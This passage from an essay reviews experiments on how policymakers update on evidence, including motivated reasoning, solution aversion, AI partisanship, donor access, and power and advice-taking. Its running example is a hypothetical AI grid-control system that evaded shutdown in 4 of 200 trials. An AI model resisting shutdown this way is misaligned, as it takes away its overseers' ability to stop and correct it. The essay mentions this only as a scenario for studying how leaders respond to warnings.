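Vivalt and Coville asked people to imagine a programme to raise school enrolment in a place where 90 percent of children were already enrolled. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects, saw invented results from two studies, and then assigned probabilities again. The researchers chose the results relative to each person's first guess, so that some people saw better results than they had predicted and others saw worse.

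They compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining a belief with new evidence. It gives more weight to whichever of the two is more precise:

new belief = old belief + k × (result − old belief)

k = V(belief) ÷ [V(belief) + V(result)]

V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. If the margin of error covers 95 percent of the likely values, V is (margin / 1.96)².

Suppose an official expects the programme to raise enrolment by 2 percentage points, give or take 2.3, which gives a V of about 1.4. The two studies report effects of 1 and 4 points, each with a margin of 2. Their average is 2.5 points, with a margin of only about 1.4 points because two studies together are more precise than one, so its V is about 0.5. Then k is 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 0.5), or 0.74, and the official should now expect 2 + 0.74 × (2.5 − 2) = 2.37 points. If the news were bad, the studies would report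 0 and 3 points, and the official should lower the estimate to 1.63 points.

The policymakers' answers were higher than this. Vivalt and Coville worked out how far each person would have had to misread the results for Bayes' rule to produce the belief that the person reported. The median policymaker answered as if the results had been 0.52 points better than they were. Applying that median to the example gives the beliefs in the last column:

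| | Average result | Belief by Bayes' rule | Belief implied by policymakers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 2.5 | 2.37 | 2.75 |
| Bad news | 1.5 | 1.63 | 2.01 |

The good news raises this official's estimate by three quarters of a point, and the bad news has almost no effect. But the figure of 0.52 comes from a small group and narrowly misses statistical significance. The median for the whole sample was 0.23. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and didn't find it, so it is far from certain that officials in general discount bad news.

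The two studies agree more closely on how people treat uncertainty. If each result in the example had a margin of 3 points instead of 2, k would fall to about 0.55, because less precise evidence deserves less weight. Vivalt and Coville found that people adjusted too little for wide margins, although this was not clear in every version of the analysis. Officials in Brazil were shown evidence from a study in Colombia that had about eleven times as many participants as one in Jamaica. By Bayes' rule, they should have given the Colombian study about eleven times as much weight relative to their own guesses, but they gave it less than twice as much.

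These errors can build up. Vivalt and Coville simulated what a typical person in their sample would believe after seeing six studies of a programme. The person would expect an effect of 4.5 points where Bayes' rule gives 4.1, which is a small error. The person's overconfidence is more worrying, because the range they were 95 percent sure contained the true effect would be 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

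### Dangers with no trial to cite

Governments have tried reminder letters and school programmes many times, but nobody can run a trial in which countries lose control of an AI system. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials prefer large studies and studies from places like their own, and neither kind exists for an unprecedented danger. The Brazilian officials cared less about where a study came from, but they too were looking at programmes that another country had already run.

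Under Bayes' rule, officials should give less weight to evidence from places unlike their own. Suppose the official in the enrolment example learns that both studies come from a very different country, and thinks the effect at home could differ from theirs by as much as 5 points either way. This adds about 6.5 to the V of the result. Then k drops from 0.74 to 0.17, and the good news should raise the official's estimate only from 2 to 2.08. An observer might call the official closed-minded for changing the estimate so little, even though the official applied the rule correctly.

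The prime minister deciding on the electricity grid has the same problem. The adviser could run 2,000 more shutdown trials to pin down the failure rate, but they would not show whether the AI system would behave the same way when running a real grid. For that, the adviser needs to explain how training could have produced this behaviour. If the prime minister finds the explanation convincing, the trials become much more relevant. The argument for a new danger therefore has to rely more on causal explanation than the argument for a tax letter does. None of these experiments tested how officials respond to a causal explanation, or asked them to judge the chance of a single disaster, such as the adviser's 2 percent.

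Lee's experiment may be the closest parallel, because warnings about new technologies often rest on what experts think. But Lee used established findings, whereas experts on AI disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. An official who hears from two of them may reasonably change their view less than one who hears a consensus.

Officials may also respond to uncertainty by paying for more research. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of their participants to divide money between cash transfers, school meals and further study, and promised to carry out one person's choice. People who saw wide margins of error for cash transfers gave about 8 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers and about 6 points more to research. Funding more research is sensible when waiting does little harm, but it is a poor response to a danger that could arrive before the research is finished.

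The mayors' decision was also easier for reasons unrelated to statistics. A mayor who sends reminder letters can see within a year or so whether more money comes in. A prime minister who refuses the grid licence immediately faces higher electricity prices and an angry company, and never finds out whether granting it would have led to a blackout. The Brazilian results therefore show that heads of government will act on evidence when doing so requires little sacrifice and serves their interests. They give much weaker support to the idea that evidence alone would persuade a leader to give up something valuable.

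These experiments can still help advocates present their evidence. In a follow-up with online workers rather than officials, Vivalt and Coville found that people judged a study's precision better from its sample size than from a margin of error. If officials are similar, the adviser should tell the prime minister that the system evaded shutdown in 4 of 200 trials, rather than that the rate was 2 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 5 percent.

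## When do decision-makers bend evidence towards what they already want?

The Brazilian mayors who adopted tax reminder letters had no reason to hope that the letters would fail. A decision-maker who hears a warning about a technology often does hope that the warning is wrong, perhaps because a company has promised jobs or the government has already told voters that the technology is safe. Kunda calls the wish to reach a particular answer a directional goal, as opposed to an accuracy goal.

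People who want to reach a particular conclusion usually don't realise that this is influencing them. According to Kunda, the bias lies in how they justify that conclusion. They search their memory selectively, so a student who wants to expect good marks may recall past successes and overlook failures. They also look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies that used different methods, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups were more critical of the methods of the study they disagreed with, objecting, for example, that its sample was too small.

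People can also choose a standard that gives the answer they want. When psychologists ask people how likely a particular car was to be green, most ignore information about how common green cars are. But people who had to answer as the green car company's lawyer used that information, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare.

A prime minister who wants cheap electricity could find reasons to discount the finding that the AI system evaded shutdown in 4 of 200 trials. The prime minister would recall earlier technology scares that came to nothing, and would think 200 trials too few, even if they had accepted the company's savings forecast after a pilot in a single town. They might also decide that the system should be compared with human operators, who make mistakes too. These are all reasonable points, so the prime minister would not feel biased.

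Unwelcome evidence can still persuade people. In the capital punishment experiment, a single study at first swayed readers on both sides, before they read a list of criticisms of it. A company that wants the grid licence may therefore not need to disprove the adviser's trials if it can supply a page of plausible objections.

### A table with one right answer

Baekgaard et al., in *Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested Danish politicians for this kind of bias. In November 2014 they wrote to all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 answered. Councils decide whether public or private suppliers run many local services, and the parties disagree about which is better. The councillors first gave their general views on this. Later in the survey, some of them saw these invented figures and had to pick the school that performed best:

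| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

The right answer is the private school, where 84 percent of parents (47 of 56) were satisfied, compared with 77 percent (107 of 139) at the public school. But a hasty reader will choose the public school because it had more than twice as many satisfied parents.

Other councillors saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, or with the schools called A and B. A parallel version asked about road maintenance. With the neutral labels, 73 to 77 percent of councillors answered correctly, and their views on public services made no clear difference. With the real labels, their views mattered a great deal. These are the percentages of correct answers that the researchers' statistical models imply for councillors with the strongest views:

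| Better supplier in the table | Strongest supporters of private provision | Strongest supporters of public provision |
|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98% | 56% |
| Public school | 42% | 92% |
| Private road supplier | 89% | 38% |
| Public road supplier | 61% | 84% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the other three are unlikely to be. Two of the figures are below the 50 percent councillors would have averaged by tossing a coin. The layout of the table councillors read probably explains this. The worse school always had the larger number of satisfied parents, so councillors who wanted it to win could stop reading there, while those who wanted it to lose had a reason to check the next column.

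Many politicians also misjudge evidence when they have no such motive. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies, most of whom treated unreliable evidence as informative. But weak statistical skills alone would not explain the Danish results, because the errors tended to favour what each councillor already believed.

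### More rows and more accountability

In a third experiment, Baekgaard et al. gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures on rehabilitation after injuries. Each row showed the same supplier doing better, by about the same margin. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce the influence of the councillors' views, but it didn't. When the private supplier was better, the share of the strongest supporters of private provision who answered correctly rose from 77 percent with one row to 92 percent with five. Among the strongest supporters of public provision, the share fell from about 50 to about 42 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

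As the evidence increased, the gap between the two camps widened mainly because councillors got better at reading figures they liked. When the public supplier was better, the gap also grew, but not by enough to rule out chance. The researchers' popular account, Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, therefore overstated the result by describing politicians as doubling down when they get more evidence. Every extra row contained the same trap as the first, with larger raw numbers for the worse supplier, so we can infer little from the experiment about how politicians would respond to a different kind of evidence, such as a real blackout after 200 laboratory trials.

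Having to defend a judgement might be expected to make people more careful. Kunda reviews many experiments in which it did, mostly because people who knew they would have to justify themselves thought harder from the start. Danish researchers tried this on 889 councillors in late 2014, using a similar table about care for the elderly, and later on 2,109 members of the public. Some people learned in advance that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed with them. The estimated shares of correct answers were:

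| | Result fits the person's views | Result contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 92% | 57% |
| Councillors, justification required | 98% | 44% |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% |
| Public, justification required | 81% | 47% |

Having to justify their answers seemed to make members of the public less biased, though the evidence for that is weak. It made councillors more biased. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since councillors in a separate experiment spent about a fifth longer looking at the figures when they had to justify their answers. The increase in bias came from councillors who had been in office for at least five years, and those elected the year before showed no such effect. When the figures went against them, the experienced councillors more often argued from other considerations, such as fairness or staff training. This fits the idea that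 politicians learn on the job to defend a position, but the researchers had not designed the experiment to test it. They had also invited the same 2,445 councillors to the school experiment in the same month, so the two sets of results are not independent.

In another Danish experiment, politicians changed the standard by which they judged schools. Those on the left usually cared more about pupils' well-being than about academic results, but they put academic results first when they saw figures in which public schools did better academically.

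An adviser might therefore do better to show a prime minister the shutdown trials in private, before the prime minister comments publicly on the grid. No experiment appears to have tested this on leaders. But a minister who first hears about the trials in a televised hearing has to produce a defence on the spot, much as councillors did in the Danish study.

### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

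The Danish tables follow a design by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who gave Americans figures about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream figures better than others did. With the handgun figures, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. As a result, liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more about the figures than those who were not. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy. On their account, skilled people check the arithmetic selectively, when their first impression is unwelcome.

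Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Kahan and Ellen Peters reported a successful replication, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans. The evidence that people lean towards their own side is much stronger than the evidence that clever people lean further. An advocate therefore can't assume that a minister with an engineering degree will be harder or easier to persuade.

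### Distrust can look like wishful thinking

Druckman and McGrath object that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning could equally come from people who want the truth but distrust the source or have good reasons for their earlier beliefs. Suppose the adviser's institute predicted three disasters that never happened. A prime minister might ignore its fourth warning because of that record, which may be good reasoning, or because the licence is popular, which is not. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

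The objection applies to the Danish experiments too. A councillor who has watched private contractors fail for ten years might doubt that one small table shows that the private supplier is better. Baekgaard et al. admit that they can't exclude this, but consider it less likely because they asked councillors to judge only from the table. They also argue that councillors who were honestly learning from the table should have been swayed by its extra rows, but the effect of those rows was clear in only half of the third experiment, which weakens this argument. Some councillors may also have known the right answer but given the one that suited their side, since partisans often treat factual questions in surveys as a chance to state an opinion.

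To tell whether people doubt evidence because of what they already believe or because of what they could lose, researchers need people who have the same beliefs but different things to lose. Kunda came close to this with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men who drank a lot did not share this doubt, as they should have if it came from heavy drinkers already thinking caffeine was safe. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor, which suggests that women doubted the article when they would have suffered if it was right.

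Researchers could do something similar with officials by varying the messenger and the stakes separately. If the prime minister is persuaded after an independent laboratory repeats the shutdown trials, distrust of the adviser was probably the problem. If the prime minister is persuaded only once there is another source of cheap electricity, the desire for the licence was probably the obstacle. The distinction matters to advocates because a more trusted messenger can help with distrust but does little to persuade a leader who would lose something by believing the message.

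### Doubting a danger because of its remedy

People sometimes resist evidence of a danger because of what they would lose from the proposed remedy, more than from the danger itself. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argue that this explains part of the division over climate change in the United States. In one of their experiments, Americans read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy response. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22 percent of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, such as through new green technology, 55 percent did, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014). The policy made no difference to Democrats. But on crime, liberals who supported gun control played down violent break-ins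 when the proposed answer was looser gun laws.

Campbell and Kay's design deals with part of Druckman and McGrath's objection. It randomly assigned the policy each person read about, so the two groups of Republicans should have started with similar beliefs about the climate. Distrust could still have affected the results, because a reader might take a carbon tax as a sign that the statement came from a political opponent. A better version would have a named scientist give the forecast and somebody else propose the policy.

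The size of the effect is also very uncertain. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, from both parties. If 30 Republicans read each version, for example, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 56 percentage points. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Campbell and Kay, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six messages had clear effects on several attitudes, but only of 1 to 4 points, and the effects varied little by party. Attitudes are not the same as belief in a forecast, but a 33-point gap from a change of remedy would be exceptional.

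None of the participants were leaders, but leaders may have more at stake in the remedy than voters do. Warnings about AI usually come with calls for regulation and a slowdown. A leader who has promised growth, or who fears falling behind a rival country, has a reason to dislike both. After presenting the shutdown trials, the adviser could propose keeping AI off the grid for five years, or requiring the company to build and pay for a manual off switch. If solution aversion affects prime ministers too, they will find the 2 percent estimate more believable when it comes with the off switch than with the five-year ban.

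The gentler proposal, an off switch, could backfire on the adviser. It helps persuade the prime minister that the danger is real, but if only the five-year ban would make the grid safe, the prime minister will wrongly think the off switch has dealt with it.

### How AI acquired party sides

*How New Issues Become Polarized* examines a survey from late 2021 and early 2022 and four state laws from 2019 to 2022. This evidence suggests where party preferences about remedies come from.

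In the survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. They differed much more over remedies. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted lighter oversight, and they were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own expertise in AI. This suggests that disliking a remedy does not always make people deny the problem. But the question about risks did not propose any regulation, and in Campbell and Kay's experiments people doubted the problem only when a specific remedy was proposed. Only about 2 percent of legislators replied, or roughly 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats, which is too few to detect small differences between the parties.

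The laws show that describing the problem in a particular way, or proposing a particular remedy, could bring out party loyalties. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters began by warning of racial bias, and opponents called the problem theoretical. The Republican sponsor then switched to transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the algorithm gave each factor. Legislators dropped the requirement to prove the algorithms were free of bias, kept public access to the data, and passed the bill unanimously. One of its strongest supporters was the head of the American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose business if algorithms replaced cash bail.

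A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. It passed with support from both parties. Under a 2021 amendment, employers who relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person also had to report the race of applicants and of those they hired. The amendment contained no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, partly because they saw reporting as a burden on small businesses.

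Witnesses may also have mattered. When Colorado debated AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed the bill, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes, including those of vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The academics may have helped win those votes, since in the survey legislators of both parties were equally willing to consult academics on specific AI questions. But the later bill restricted police and schools rather than private insurers, which may have been easier for Republicans to accept whoever testified. All four bills also became law, so the cases leave out any bills that failed because the parties had already taken sides.

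A broader count suggests the same. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. Democrats were more likely to support bills that protected consumers, for instance from discrimination by an algorithm. Support for the other bills, many of them meant to attract investment, did not clearly follow party lines.

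These findings suggest that a warning about loss of control starts with an advantage over one about biased algorithms, because the problem is new and the parties haven't spent decades arguing about whether machines will obey an order to shut down. The remedies are less likely to be politically neutral. Licensing, mandatory testing and a government agency with enough staff to do both all raise the old argument about the size of government, and a legislator who has taken a side in that argument has a reason to doubt the warning.

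## How much do votes, money and standing weigh in a leader's judgement?

Legislators answer to their voters as well as their parties. In the summer of 2008, the New Mexico legislature met in a special session to consider the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

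This experiment measured real votes, whereas few experiments on politicians measure action at all. In Druckman's model of attitudes, the polls probably changed a score rather than a weight. The legislators already cared what their voters thought, and the polls corrected their beliefs about voters' opinions. They may have cared because they wanted to keep their seats, or because they felt a duty to represent people. The experiment can't separate these two motives, and a poll would be a status-based argument only if it appealed to the wish to keep a seat.

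The size of the effect is also uncertain, because legislators who received poll results may have shared them with colleagues who didn't. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, allowed for this and estimated an effect nearly twice as large. But Coppock (2016) reported a coding error in that analysis, so the larger figure isn't reliable.

No group of legislators received technical evidence about the proposals instead of a poll. The experiment therefore shows that voters' opinions matter to legislators, but not that they matter more to them than technical evidence. Polls can also weaken the case of the person who commissions them. If the adviser surveys the prime minister's voters about the electricity grid and most want cheaper power, the prime minister has a new reason to grant the licence.

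### What donors get

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The offices belonged to all the representatives of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members had agreed to attend, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called them donors, and the rest called them constituents. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, recorded the most senior person each office made available:

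| Most senior person at the meeting | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Calling the visitors donors had little effect on whether they got a meeting, but it had a considerable effect on whom they met. Five of 64 members of Congress met donors and three of 127 met constituents, numbers small enough that the gap could be due to chance. The gaps for senior staff are much harder to explain by chance.

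The emails didn't say that the visitors had given money to the representative. An office may have hoped for a first donation, or wanted to stop the money going to an opponent. It may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared a lot about the bill, and responded to that rather than to the money.

Kalla and Broockman varied the messenger but not the argument. Both emails promised to explain why the representative's "base" wanted the bill, so every office received some appeal to its own interests. The experiment measured attention rather than support for the bill. Only nine representatives cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups. The offices of several of these nine had never answered the emails, and the bill never came to a vote.

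Studies that compare donations with votes haven't settled whether money buys more than a meeting with a politician. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 review in which more than three quarters of the research on campaign money was inconclusive or contradicted the idea that it has influence. These comparisons can overstate or understate the effect of donations. Money will seem to buy votes when it doesn't if groups give to politicians who already agree with them. If groups give to waverers instead, donations may seem to have no effect even when they work, because the recipients started out less friendly than other politicians.

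The evidence on money suggests that the adviser with a warning about the grid may get a meeting with the prime minister, instead of an aide, by bringing along two of the factory owners who fund the party's campaigns, but nobody has shown that this would make the prime minister more likely to believe the warning.

### Who decides when voters aren't watching?

Voters can only punish a politician over an issue they care enough about to remember at an election. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how highly people rank an issue among the country's problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that AI has so little salience that elites and lobbies, not the public, will decide AI policy. They expect this to favour fast development in the United States, because of industry lobbying and the Trump administration's own views. They also point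 to new political funds that aim to elect legislators who oppose AI regulation.

Their evidence comes from a survey by the Seismic Foundation, which works to mobilise the public on AI risks and employs two of the paper's authors. In June 2025 it questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern. Yet when asked about AI directly, 57 percent were worried about its effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Citing several polls, Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about loss of control at around 60 percent too.

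A poll showing public concern about an issue may not sway politicians if the issue decides few votes. A British parliamentarian could believe the poll that ControlAI cited on an AI regulator and still expect to lose no votes by ignoring it, because hardly anyone who wants a regulator will choose a candidate for that reason.

Low salience may also help the adviser. A politician whose voters aren't watching risks as little by listening to a scientist as by listening to a lobbyist. When American states passed their early laws on AI, few voters had a view, and lawmakers of both parties deferred to non-partisan experts. Trippenbach and colleagues take the link between low salience and elite control from research on other issues and do not test it for AI. Raising the salience of AI could weaken the lobbies but also push the parties into taking sides.

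Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what might mobilise the public. The messages covered six themes, including jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most population groups. The researchers therefore recommend campaigning on jobs and children, hoping that people mobilised by these issues will also support measures against catastrophic risks.

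The test has limits that bear on this plan. Warnings of extinction ranked last, but some theme had to, so the ranking doesn't show that they leave people unmoved. Picking a message is also much easier than writing to a legislator. In the researchers' focus groups, people worried about their jobs rarely saw the problem as political and thought it was up to them to retrain.

The plan could also succeed and still produce the wrong laws. Politicians tend to address whatever voters are angry about. In this case that might mean retraining schemes and age limits for chatbots, which would not make the grid's AI system shut down when ordered to.

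### Does feeling powerful make people ignore advice?

A leader's power could affect how any warning is received, including a purely technical one. Psychologists usually study this with guessing games. A participant guesses some quantity, sees an adviser's guess, and then guesses again. The weight that the participant gives to the advice is:

weight = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

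A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means the participant adopted it completely. The Brazilian officials who saw studies of childhood programmes gave them a weight of a little over a third. Someone who knows about as much as the adviser will usually do best by averaging the two guesses, which gives a weight of 0.5.

To make people feel powerful, researchers often ask them to write for a few minutes about a time when they had power over someone. Others write about a time when someone had power over them. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, used this method in two experiments, and Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, used it in four. Three of the experiments produced these average weights:

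| Experiment | Participants | Weight after recalling a lack of power | Weight after recalling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, coins in a jar | 254 adults | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| See and colleagues, university fees | 126 students | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Tost and colleagues, coins in a jar | 132 students | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Suppose the prime minister thinks the chance of a serious blackout is 0.5 percent, and the adviser says 2 percent. With the weights in the top row, the prime minister would end up at about 0.9 percent when feeling powerless and 0.8 percent when feeling powerful, a difference that would rarely decide a licence. With the weights in the bottom row, the estimates would be 1.4 and 0.7 percent, and that larger gap might change the decision.

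See and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence. In the larger of their experiments, people who had recalled having power rated their confidence at 4.32 out of 7, compared with 3.90 for those who had recalled lacking it, although their first guesses were no more accurate. In the experiment on university fees, the people who felt powerful also made less accurate final guesses, with an average error of $10,015 against $8,748. The paper's summary presents this difference as a finding, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

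Their evidence from real workplaces is weaker. They asked 208 people who were about to start business school to rate their own power at work, and asked colleagues how well these people took advice. The simple correlation between power and taking advice was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. A clear link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the colleagues had known the person, and whether they thought the person was a good leader.

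### Why might experts do no better?

In an experiment by Tost and colleagues, students who had recalled having power often ignored advice, even from an expert. The 199 students guessed people's weight from photographs. Some learned that their adviser had been in the top 5 percent of an earlier group, and others that the adviser had been average. Those who had recalled a lack of power ignored the average adviser in 31 percent of their guesses and the expert in only 7 percent. Those who had recalled having power ignored both kinds of adviser more than half the time.

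Tost and colleagues think that rivalry explains this. In their view, accepting an expert's help means admitting to needing it, so powerful people start to compete with the expert over who is right. In a further experiment, 202 adults wrote about having power, then learned that they would later either cooperate or compete with their adviser. Those who expected to compete ignored 39 percent of the expert advice, compared with 15 percent for those who expected to cooperate.

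If this is correct, even a purely technical warning affects the prime minister's standing, because it reminds them that the adviser knows something they don't. The adviser might then do better to work through the shutdown trials with the prime minister's staff than to present finished conclusions.

These results warrant caution. In the experiment with 132 students, the gap between people who felt powerful and people who felt powerless was about 1.4 standard deviations. The same writing task produced a gap of less than half a standard deviation in the larger experiment by See and colleagues. An effect of 1.4 standard deviations from writing a few sentences needs independent confirmation.

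Francesca Gino, one of the authors, also later faced allegations of misconduct. According to Many Co-Authors, a project by six researchers who had worked with her, Harvard requested the retraction of four articles over concerns about data tampering. The paper on power and advice was not one of them. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued the university, which revoked her tenure in 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). None of this shows that anything is wrong with the experiments on power, which had two other authors, but it makes replicating them more valuable.

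### How well does research on power replicate?

Similar experiments on power have often failed when other researchers repeated them. See and colleagues built partly on a finding that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's viewpoint. FORRT's public record of replications lists one attempt to repeat that finding, under the entry *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. That attempt, by a large collaboration called Many Labs 3, failed. The same record includes a 2025 attempt to repeat *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, which found no significant difference between the powerful and powerless groups among 265 people. A student project also failed to repeat the main result of *From Power to Inaction*. These experiments did not measure advice taking, so they count against the general method more than against the particular result on advice taking.

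The writing task may not even make people feel powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern* describes three studies whose designs the researchers had registered in advance. In two of them, common methods of this kind did not significantly change people's sense of power. See and colleagues and Tost and colleagues checked whether the task had worked by asking how powerful people had felt in the situation they wrote about. Anyone who had followed the instructions would have given the expected answer, whatever they felt during the experiment.

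Participants may also guess what the researchers want. Someone who has just written about being in charge may think the experiment calls for decisive behaviour. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, argues that this problem affects much of the experimental work on the harmful effects of power. Tost and colleagues tried to prevent it by presenting the writing task and the guessing task as separate studies.

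Studies of real power holders don't use the writing task, but people who gain power may already have differed from others. Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich found that assertive, self-directed people take less advice but also make more accurate first guesses. Some apparent arrogance in leaders may therefore be justified confidence, at least on subjects they know well, but few prime ministers know much about how AI systems behave under shutdown orders.

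Fast and colleagues used more varied methods in the five experiments reported in *Power and overconfident decision making*. One measured people's power at work, and another gave people roles with more or less power. Feeling powerful led people to make overconfident decisions that lost them money. The link disappeared when people were not thinking about their power. This suggests that an adviser who opens with flattery, by telling the prime minister that the decision will be historic, could make the technical evidence that follows less persuasive. No experiment appears to have tested this sequence on leaders.

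### What does fear of losing face do?

Power and status are different, so a prime minister with full legal control of the grid can still worry about looking foolish. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon studied this worry in an experiment with senior officials and military officers attending a leadership programme at Harvard (*Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, 2015). He prompted some of them to think about losing status, then measured how readily participants kept putting resources into a failing course of action. Fear of losing status made them persist more, but having power reduced this effect.

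This is unusually direct evidence about people in senior positions, although the task was artificial and the participants were not heads of government. The result differs from that of the guessing games, in which feeling powerful made judgement worse. Both can be true, because taking advice and abandoning a failing project are different tasks. A leader who feels secure may listen less to advisers but find it easier to admit a mistake.

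The result suggests that the timing of a status-based warning matters a great deal. Before the prime minister grants the grid licence, "you will be remembered for this disaster" is a reason to refuse it. Once the licence is public and the first problems appear, the same warning could make the prime minister spend more on the system, because refusing to back down may look like the way to avoid humiliation.

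Renshon found a similar pattern between countries in *Status Deficits and War* (2016), which estimates each state's standing from the network of diplomats states send one another. States with less recognition than expected for their material power were more likely to start wars and smaller armed disputes. Starting a conflict and winning one both tended to raise a state's standing over the next five to ten years, so the strategy was not irrational. These are correlations, and other governments may withhold recognition from a state because it already behaves aggressively.

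### Bombs as symbols

Nuclear weapons offer the best-known evidence that national standing can influence decisions about a dangerous technology. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a state may build the bomb because it faces a military threat, because scientists, officers or politicians at home stand to gain, or because it sees the bomb as something a modern and important country should have. Sagan compared the bomb's symbolic role to that of a national airline or an Olympic team.

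France is Sagan's main example of the bomb as a symbol. French leaders said they could not rely on American protection from the Soviet Union, but other countries in Western Europe had much the same worry and did not build a bomb. Charles de Gaulle also spoke of nuclear weapons as part of France's greatness. The comparison with its neighbours suggests that security doesn't fully explain France's decision, but it can't prove that prestige explains the rest, because France also had more of the necessary scientists and money than most of them.

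Sagan argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, helped turn a nuclear test from a sign of importance into a sign of irresponsibility. Giving up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s helped Ukraine present itself as a respectable new state, but it also received money and security assurances in return. If Sagan is right, an appeal to a country's standing can support restraint as well as speed up a race, depending on what other countries admire at the time.

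In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans asks why most leaders who could have sought the bomb did not. Hymans analysed leaders' speeches in France, Australia, Argentina and India to see whether each leader saw the nation's main rival as an enemy with opposed interests, and whether the leader saw the nation as that rival's equal or better. Leaders who combined fear of the rival with pride in the nation, whom Hymans calls oppositional nationalists, were the ones who wanted the bomb. Argentina's governments, which had the pride without the fear, insisted on developing their own nuclear technology and resented foreign controls, but according to Hymans they were not trying to build a weapon.

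On this account, the effect of an appeal to national standing depends on more than a leader's pride. "Our country should lead in AI" might make one leader want the most powerful system in the world, and another want a domestic industry that foreigners can't regulate. The evidence covers only four countries, however, and speeches show only what leaders say in public. A leader who had already decided to build a bomb might talk about enemies and national greatness to justify it. Hymans tried to avoid this problem by using speeches from before the nuclear decisions, which helps only if the leader had not privately decided earlier.

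An appeal to the nation's standing is mostly analytic by the resignation test. It becomes status-based when leaders treat the country's rank as their own, as de Gaulle arguably did.

### Are leaders different from everyone else?

Much of this evidence comes from students, legislators or mid-ranking officials. Its value for understanding presidents and prime ministers depends on whether people in power think differently from other people. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) pools 162 comparisons from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Kertzer concludes that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions.

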